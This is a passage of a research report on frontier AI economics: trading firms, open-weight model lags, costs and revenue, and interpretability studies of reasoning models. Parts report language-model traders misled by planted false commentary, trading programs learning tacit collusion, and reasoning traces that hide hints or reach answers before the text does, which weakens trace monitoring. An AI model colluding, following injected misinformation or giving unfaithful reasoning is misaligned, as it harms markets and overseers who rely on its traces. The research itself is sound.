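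Some of the work becomes public. Capital Fund Management's laboratory lets its researchers publish and doesn't require them to produce trading models. Hedge funds and trading firms mostly compete with AI laboratories for the same few people, and lately their losses have been more visible. Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and people from the hedge fund Two Sigma have gone to Anthropic. Only a few Google DeepMind scientists have moved the other way, to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. A trading firm secretly building a frontier model would probably need to attract many more.

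Other funds buy access to frontier models. Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic* reports that ExodusPoint, a hedge fund with about $15 billion, is adding Claude to its internal AI platform, which more than 80% of its employees use each week. The fund tested leading models on investment research, operations and programming, and chose Claude as the strongest. The fund says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves its operations team about four analyst hours a day. That saving is useful but modest, and any competitor can buy the same tool.

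In June 2026 Citadel Securities published two notes about who will use the best models. In the better-known one, *The Frontier is Not for Everyone*, Shah (2026) warns investors that AI companies may earn less than the market expects. He thinks most businesses will settle for cheaper models that are good enough, while frontier models will remain valuable to a smaller group of firms with large balance sheets, strong research teams, their own data and problems worth spending heavily to solve. A large trading firm fits this description well, although Shah does not say so.

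Flight (2026) argues in *Tokenomics* that because computing power is scarce, its price directs it to the users who gain most from it. A trading firm may earn millions from a slightly better prediction, while an office that summarises documents gains little from using the strongest model. He cites a fall in an index of spending on language models as evidence of a shift to cheaper models, though the index can also fall when prices drop. He expects better chips and more electricity to ease the shortage over time.

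The forecast is plausible for ordinary commercial use, but price also reflects ability to pay. A university studying a disease might do more good with a frontier model than a trading firm would, yet be unable to outbid the firm.

### Why a trading firm might keep a model to itself

A trading firm has a strong reason to keep a good model private, because the model's predictions are worth less when other firms have them too. Each firm that buys an asset it expects to rise pushes the price up, which leaves less profit for the others.

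For example, suppose a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 1%, and every $100 million of buying raises the average price paid by 0.1%. If one firm buys *q* dollars' worth and all informed firms together buy *Q*, that firm earns

*q* × (*g* − *kQ*)

where *g* is the predicted rise and *k* measures how strongly buying moves the price. If each firm chooses its best amount given what the others do, the results are:

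| Firms with the prediction | Each buys | Each earns | All earn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | $333 million | $1.11 million | $2.22 million |
| 10 | $91 million | $83,000 | $830,000 |

A firm that shared its prediction with one competitor would lose more than half its profit. It would sell the model only for a price that at least covered that loss, and a buyer who could earn only $1.11 million would not pay that much. Jane Street also has the money to work in private. It earned $39.6 billion from trading in 2025, not far below OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion in late 2026.

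The same arithmetic limits how much a firm can gain from extra capital. In the example, a lone firm that bought $1 billion of shares instead of $500 million would earn nothing, because its own buying would push the price up by the full predicted rise. But if the firm used a better model to find a share about to rise by 2%, it could buy $1 billion and earn $10 million, four times its profit on the $500 million purchase. A limit on trading size therefore doesn't remove the incentive to build a better model in secret.

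More computing power may also loosen the limit. Companies like Hudson River Trading can use it to make larger trades over longer periods, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave(CRWV.US)再获金融巨头订单* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Spreading a purchase over weeks moves the price less than making it in seconds. But there is little public evidence on these limits, since each firm keeps its figures private.

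Trading is also only one way to make money from a general model. Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was well above Jane Street's quarterly average of $9.9 billion in 2025, though trading is usually far more profitable. A firm that kept its model purely for trading would give up the income from selling programming, research and other services. It might do better to sell an older version and trade with the newest.

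### Market models and reasoning models

Trading firms usually build models that are very different from R1 or Claude. These models take in prices, orders and other market data and predict what will happen next. Jane Street describes its work as training large models on "massive volumes of noisy data". Such a model can be extremely valuable even if it can't write a program or plan a cyberattack. OODA Loop's *After DeepSeek, Chinese fund managers beat High-Flyer’s path to AI* notes that most of the Chinese funds now investing in AI use it to produce trading signals and do not develop models like DeepSeek's.

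Reinforcement learning also works less well on markets than on mathematics. R1-Zero learned from a program that checked whether each answer was right, but a trade's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether the trade was a good one. If a strategy is right 51% of the time, a researcher needs about 10,000 independent trades to distinguish it from coin tosses with reasonable confidence, because at that sample size the one-point advantage is twice the standard error. By then the market may have changed. Alex Davies, Jump's chief technology officer, points out that a market changes as soon as traders act on a good prediction, whereas nobody makes a language harder in order to confuse a translation program.

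CoreWeave's remark that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab" is therefore weak evidence that the firm has a hidden general model, especially since it comes from a supplier praising its customer. Still, a reasoning model can read company reports, write trading software and suggest strategies for a market model to test, so a firm that does all this in-house may eventually want a general model of its own.

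This difference also makes DeepSeek a poor test of the argument for secrecy. Liang did not give away the predictions on which High-Flyer trades by publishing a language model. DeepSeek shows that trading profits can finance open research when the owner wants them to. No comparable case has settled whether a fund would publish a model that was earning it large profits.

### When many traders use similar models

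Frontier AI could also make markets less stable, even if no single firm has an exclusive model. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models tend to make the same trading mistakes. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios, averaged five responses to each, and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value. Then they measured how closely the remaining parts matched.

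This matters because independent mistakes cancel out in a crowd and shared ones do not. If *N* traders make errors with variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, of which the second term made up 0.010. Ten models would therefore have a combined variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent.

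More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the statistics make it look. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

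The researchers next simulated a market for one stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Language models traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random, while a market maker quoted prices with a 0.5% spread. As language models replaced the noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between the price and the true value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously.

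The result reversed when every trader received the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one. When only language models traded, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% with neutral commentary.

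The test was severe because the messages were unanimous and never stopped, and no experienced traders were present to profit from the mispricing. Real firms also set loss limits and switch off strategies that fail. The experiment shows that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but not how often this would happen in a real market.

Trading programs might also learn to avoid competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several informed trading programs used reinforcement learning. The programs earned more than they normally would under competition, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. In some conditions, they learned to hold back because aggressive trading provoked the others to trade aggressively too. In others, they gave up aggressive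 strategies after a few unlucky losses and never learned that those strategies would have been profitable.

In the earlier example, two competing firms each buy $333 million and earn $1.11 million, but each would earn $1.25 million if both bought only $250 million. Either could then make $1.41 million by raising its own purchases to $375 million, so the arrangement lasts only if something discourages cheating. Competition cases usually depend on showing an agreement between people, which makes cooperation between programs hard to prosecute. However, the programs in the study were much simpler than language models, and they practised for a very long time in an unchanging market.

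In a December 2025 report cited by Ross and colleagues, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that as institutions adopt similar models, their behaviour may become more uniform and harder to supervise. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, had raised similar concerns in November 2024. It also warned that many institutions rely on a few companies for chips, cloud services and pretrained models.

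The withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 showed how suddenly a supplier's model can become unavailable. A fund that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can't lose its model that way. But it may still make the same mistakes as everyone else, because two capable models from different companies resembled each other more than two weak models from the same company did in Ross and colleagues' experiment.

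## How far do open weights spread capability and power?

Recent open-weight models have matched the best closed models after two to eight months, depending on who measures the delay and how. That is soon enough to give customers an alternative and put pressure on prices. But the strongest open models need hardware that few people own, and closed developers still collect most of the revenue. So far, open release has spread the use of capable models much further than the means to build new ones.

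### Measuring the capability lag

Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier using an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

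| Measured by | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available on each day from January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks, mostly public | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including unpublished tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
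| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

Bengio and colleagues' figure of less than a year is compatible with every row, but too broad to choose between them.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On the tests CAISI had chosen in advance, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. V4 Pro slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's public mathematics sets. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

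One explanation, which Epoch AI considers plausible, is that developers of open models tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. Another is that the unpublished tests require different skills, such as working on a long task without help. The two are hard to separate, but either would make public benchmarks understate the lag.

To combine its tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places students and exam questions on one scale. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

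1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI rates these abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly 13 times the odds. V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and about 88% of the time on an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time. The same lag can therefore matter much more on hard problems than in routine work.

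Researchers also differ on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an older closed model as matched if the open model beats it in at least 5% of the resamples. This lenient rule gives an average lag of four months. A stricter rule, requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate, would give six. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. Under the strict rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind, but under the lenient rule, a two-point difference can be treated as noise.

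The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. Measuring on release day gives a model's shortest lag, whereas Epoch's average includes the waits between releases.

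Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking vary with the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short security problems, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such networks. But in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

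### Months and ability

When the frontier moves quickly, a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen so far, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, which came out two months later, scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The estimated lag of four to seven months compares GLM-5.2 with models from before the April jumps, and AISI warns that it does not predict how soon open models will match the newer ones.

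Kimi K3 closed only part of the gap with frontier models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest ones. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to Forkast (2026), while the leading American models averaged 76%.

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, closed models led by 8% in January 2024 and 0.5% that August, and R1 briefly drew level in February 2025. By March 2026 the lead was back up to 3.3%, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese account of Mozilla's report.

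Mozilla is more optimistic. Based on the length of tasks that models can complete, it estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months at the closed rate means closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a small error in either rate would change that projection greatly. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described its report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

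All these estimates leave out models that developers keep to themselves. They therefore measure how far the public lags behind other customers, and it may lag further behind the laboratories.

### Who can run Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up

2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about ten of them. The published files are larger, at about 1.56 terabytes, probably because the number format also stores scaling factors and some parameters have higher precision. Holding them takes 12 chips. The model needs further memory for every conversation it is working on, because it keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens.

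H200s usually come in servers of eight, so the smallest practical installation would be two servers, or 16 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $280,000 a year. Serving many users takes more chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration lists at least 64, which would cost at least $1.1 million a year at the same price. A large company or a well-funded university could pay that, but most people who can download K3 could not.

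They can still use it through a hosting company, which spreads the cost over many customers. Hosts can compete to offer the same model, so a customer can switch hosts without switching models. Moonshot's licence limits this competition somewhat, since larger hosts need the company's agreement. The customer still depends on somebody else's data centre, and the host may be able to see the customer's data. Open weights therefore weaken the developer's control over users much more than the chip owners' control.

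Smaller models are easier to run privately but less capable. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the best open model of any size was three points behind the closed leader. The best that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 behind. For someone limited to a single server, the hardware limit therefore accounts for more of the lost ability than the gap between open and closed models. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

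### When ability depends on spending

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect hardware to matter more. When developers improve a model mainly through pretraining, they pay once, and every user gets the improved model at much the same price. When the improvement comes from longer reasoning, each use costs more, and users who spend more get better answers. Published weights then account for less of what the model can do, because a richer user can get results from the same file that a poorer user cannot afford.

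OpenAI's o1 rose from 74% to 93% on the AIME exam when it had 1,000 attempts at each problem instead of one. A trading firm or a large laboratory could afford a thousand attempts at every question that mattered to it. Open weights do not remove this advantage, and they could even help rich users by giving them a free model to run at that scale.

The low prices of open-weight models offset some of their disadvantage. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. Someone could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. But extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the attack and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which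 is cheaper than Opus and was released seven months before V4 Pro.

Ord's argument is strongest for problems whose answers a program can check, because a rich user can generate thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. It matters less for everyday work. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens over 36 months. A poor user can now afford that level of ability, though a rich one can afford much more.

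### Usage and revenue

The best public data on usage come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models. Open-weight models handled about a third of its tokens in late 2025 and more than half by mid-2026. In June 2026, its five busiest models were all open-weight. DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 18.4 trillion tokens, compared with 9 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, the busiest closed model.

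OpenRouter's traffic leaves out ChatGPT, Gemini and other services that model developers run themselves. Its customers chose a marketplace that makes prices easy to compare, so they probably use cheap models more than most people do. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that open models lead in tokens but not in requests. A reasoning model that writes a long trace can use more tokens on one question than a model that answers briefly uses on ten.

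Downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, show which open models people build on. By March 2026 users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times and Meta's Llama models 476 million times. One automated system can download the same file repeatedly, so these figures don't measure the number of users, but they suggest that Alibaba has become a more important supplier of open models than Meta.

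Mozilla credits open models with about a third of "real-world AI usage" but just 4% of what customers pay. The usage figure appears to be open models' share on OpenRouter, so "real-world AI usage" is too broad a description. The payment figure matches a Linux Foundation finding, reported by Tom's Hardware, that closed developers took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025.

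If open models supplied a third of the tokens for 4% of the revenue, the average closed token earned

(96% / 66.7%) / (4% / 33.3%) = 12

times as much as the average open one. The two figures cover slightly different periods, and open models may have had a smaller share in the middle of 2025. With a fifth of the tokens, the ratio would be 6. Either way, customers were paying far more for closed models at a time when cheaper ones were available on the same site.

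Part of that premium pays for closed models' advantage in reasoning, in finding information in long documents and in agent tasks, and part pays for convenience. In Mozilla's survey of developers who add AI features to software, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of the teams using open models had put them into a finished product, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Among large companies, the figures were 57% and 73%. Mozilla blames a lack of trust and of good operating tools, since large companies can most easily afford their own servers. But developers who had given up on open models were 12 percentage points more likely to report inadequate performance than those who still used them, so the models themselves may be part of the problem.

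Low revenue is good for customers but makes it harder to pay for the next model. Z.ai, which built probably the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Anthropic took in that much about every 14 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Z.ai can still raise money from investors, who valued it at $65 billion in July, but they will eventually want much higher revenue.

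### Price competition

The argument that open weights reduce concentration rests mainly on prices. Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Mozilla credits open models with much of the earlier fall in prices, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models sharply cut prices within a few months in 2024 and other developers had to respond. Better chips and more efficient software also lowered costs, so open models explain only part of the decline. But a closed developer with no competition could have kept those savings as profit.

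Open developers are still competing on price. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese company, cut prices again in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Some customers run the models themselves. The payments company Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% by serving open models on its own system, which handles 50 million requests a day. A company that could do the same may get a better price from a closed supplier without switching.

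In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say the pressure became serious only recently. They claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They also claim that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. If they are right, the 96% revenue share from 2025 may overstate the closed developers' position today.

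Bond prices offer weaker evidence on the wider economy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* finds that long-term American interest rates moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models, so investors may expect the two to affect the economy differently. However, there have been few major releases, other news moves interest rates at the same time, and a change in rates cannot show whether the gains would go to a few companies or to many.

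### The case against openness as a remedy

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the main objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that open models can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system, but argue that this does not by itself break up concentrated power, because building and running AI at scale also takes computing power, data, skilled labour and a way to reach customers, all of which large companies dominate. Openness can even strengthen those companies. When Meta published PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building neural networks, outsiders learned its methods and improved them for free. Companies can also use the word "open" to argue for lighter regulation.

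Their account of infrastructure has held up well. Five technology companies still owned most of the world's AI computing power nearly a year after R1, and anyone who rents servers to run K3 will probably pay one of a few cloud companies. But the article appeared before R1, when open models offered less competition. Price cuts and the ability to change supplier do limit a developer's power, even if they don't change who owns the data centres.

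Control may also move to the software around the model, which Mozilla calls the harness. The harness determines what the model can access, store and do. Mozilla argues that changing it can affect performance more than switching the model. A company whose harness holds a customer's files, permissions and past work could keep that customer even if equally good models were available to download.

Another objection is that openness produces a two-tier industry, in which most businesses use cheap open models that are good enough, while a few rich organisations buy the best closed ones for work where a small advantage is valuable. Shah forecasts much the same division in a 2026 note for Citadel Securities. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was nearly as reliable as GPT-5.5 on easy tasks but far worse on hard ones, which shows how the division could arise. The revenue figures are also consistent with it,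 since customers pay much more per token for closed models.

The boundary between the tiers keeps moving, though. By November, an open model could do work that only a closed model could do in September 2026, at least on Raschka's general index. The owners of the upper tier can charge high prices only while they stay ahead, so they have to keep spending. This protects customers quite well from a company that stops improving, but much less from one that improves faster than others can match or keeps its best model private.

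### How long will companies keep publishing weights?

Open weights can limit the power of closed developers only if companies keep releasing new open models, because a model that nobody updates falls behind within months. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an account of RedMonk's analysis, lists several reasons companies release them: IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Alibaba and Google hope to bring customers to their clouds. The Chinese government sees open models as a way to lead in AI and supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through an $8 billion fund and other means. None of these incentives requires a company to publish its best model.

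Two of the largest suppliers of open-weight models have already kept the weights of some models private. Meta built its reputation among developers with Llama, but in April 2026 it withheld the weights of its new flagship, Muse Spark. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. Alibaba later published the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max, but it restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version and put only a much smaller 27-billion-parameter version under a permissive licence. Moonshot also set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2.

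Developers are also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and @IT reports that the reasons are increasingly commercial. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, and never released those of a later model, Behemoth. Moonshot took 11 days with K3. A developer that sells exclusive access for a few months before publishing the weights can earn money from its model and still call it open, but the delay lengthens the capability lag by the same amount.

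New suppliers make the supply of open-weight models less fragile. Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection released models for businesses in October 2026, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo was the strongest American open-weight model at the time, but it only matched the score of a closed model from 175 days earlier. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the lag on Raschka's index on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93. A decision in Beijing to limit releases could therefore roughly double the lag, although nobody could take back the weights already published.

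### Public and decentralised projects

Fully open projects depend less on commercial motives. The Olmo models come from a non-profit institute and K2-Horizon from a university. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes how a public consortium in Switzerland used public supercomputers to train a national model, Apertus, and released its weights, data and training code.

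The larger version of Apertus, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or slightly less. A public consortium can therefore use as much training compute as a company that came within months of the frontier. Apertus did not compete with K2.5, however, because its developers had focused on legally usable data and more than 1,000 languages and had not yet trained it to reason. A rough count of operations also does not reflect differences in design and data quality. Still, the comparison suggests that a government wanting an independent reasoning model needs experienced researchers and long post-training as much as a larger supercomputer.

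Fully open projects publish the methods, data and failed experiments that companies usually keep private. Other people can learn from these projects how to train a model, and could continue the work if companies stopped publishing weights. Olmo 3.1 Think reached R1's level on the AIME exam about eleven months after R1, using about $3 million of computing. Projects of this kind are too far behind to stop a frontier developer from gaining a lead.

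Decentralised training would remove the need for a single large data centre. Ordinary training spreads a model over thousands of chips that exchange data at every step, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. This reduces communication enough for the sites to connect over the ordinary internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach on machines across three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens.

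By the same formula, training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 160 times as much, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 1,100 times INTELLECT-1's total. Decentralised training only pools existing computing power, and participants still have to own or rent suitable chips.

Reinforcement learning is easier to decentralise, because most of the work is generating answers, which separate machines can do with little communication. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. It started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so even this project depended on a large company's decision to release that model's weights.

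## What does open research on reasoning models give to science and security?

Published weights let outsiders look inside a reasoning model and experiment on it, which no ordinary paid service allows. Researchers have used this access to find out which steps of a trace affect the answer, and whether a model settles on an answer before writing it in the trace. Security teams can also run the model on their own machines, where no provider can refuse their requests. The scientific benefit is well documented, but the best-known evidence for the security benefit is a single incident in July 2026.

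### What researchers can do with the weights

A researcher who has a model's weights can read its full trace, record its activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text), and alter those activations midway to see how the output changes. The researcher can also restart a trace from any sentence and let the model continue differently.

Downloaded weights don't change, so another team can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. The provider of a closed model can alter or withdraw it. When Anthropic disabled Fable in June 2026, any outside study that depended on it had to stop for almost three weeks.

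If a developer also publishes checkpoints, researchers can resume training from an earlier stage in a new way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* did this with two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from pretraining and one from the stage after it. Both learned from exactly the same answers and random rewards, yet the results differed. The same wrong answers earned rewards in both cases, so the difference can't be explained by the theory that random rewards help stronger models more because such rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are right.

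### Which steps determine the answer?

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measured how much each sentence of a reasoning trace matters. They used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

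To test a sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model could write a different one. They ignored replacements that meant roughly the same as the original, then compared the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose that 80% of the continuations without a certain sentence end in the answer 20 and the rest in 19, while with the sentence only 10% end in 20 and 90% in 19. The sentence's importance is

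0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.36

A sentence that only changed the shares from 80% and 20% to 75% and 25% would score 0.007.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but mattered less, probably because an earlier plan had already made them almost inevitable. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. Its chance of success fell until the 13th sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. The conversion led to the correct answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, does not detect the importance of this sentence because the model has not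 yet done the calculation.

The first method needs only the full trace and the ability to restart it, so a company that hosts an open model could offer the method as a service. The study's other two methods need the weights. One examines attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. Some heads concentrated on a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and disabling those heads reduced accuracy more than disabling other heads chosen at random. The other method hides one sentence from the rest of the trace and measures how the later text changes.

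The three methods agreed only loosely. The other two methods' correlations with the first averaged about 0.2, though those for the hidden-sentence method were positive in 19 of the 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary, and 20 mathematics traces from one medium-sized model are a narrow basis for claims about reasoning in general.

### Does the trace reflect the actual computation?

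Developers and safety researchers want to read a model's trace to catch bad reasoning or harmful plans before the model acts. This works only if the trace reflects what is happening inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using multiple-choice questions with a later version of R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations so far. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, read the same part of the reasoning trace and report which answer, if any, the trace had reached. If the probe can predict the answer long before Gemini can identify it, the model has probably settled on that answer while still writing as if undecided.

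The researchers compared how steeply the accuracy of the probe and of the reader rose over the course of a trace. A difference near zero means that the answer became readable in the text at about the same pace as in the activations:

| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On easy questions, much of the written reasoning came after the model had apparently chosen an answer. In 215 of 522 R1 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. When asked what "New World Order" meant, for example, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. On hard questions, R1's text and activations changed together, so the reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer.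 The contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker for gpt-oss.

The probe can also reduce the computation R1 uses. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on the easier questions and wrote 68% fewer tokens.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would use a software tool, and in some cases it succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning trace often contained a justification for the new choice.

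But a reasoning trace can influence an answer and still explain it poorly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of R1 and two Qwen models and compared 30,000 of the resulting responses with 15,000 ordinary ones. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models did not acknowledge them.

Access to the internals doesn't guarantee an explanation either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared two checkpoints of a model on arithmetic that involves carrying digits. The researchers gave each checkpoint reasoning written by the other. Better reasoning led to better answers, but the two checkpoints responded to it in much the same way. Two experiments that altered the activations directly also failed to support a simple account of how later training changed the way the model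 carries digits.

### What weights cannot settle without the data

Some questions about a model depend on what was in its training data, such as the disputed question of why Qwen models improve when trained with random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in the training data, because the gains became small and unstable on new problems that Qwen could not have seen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that such gains don't require contamination and appear when a model is already good at a type of task, including on puzzles with no sign of contamination.

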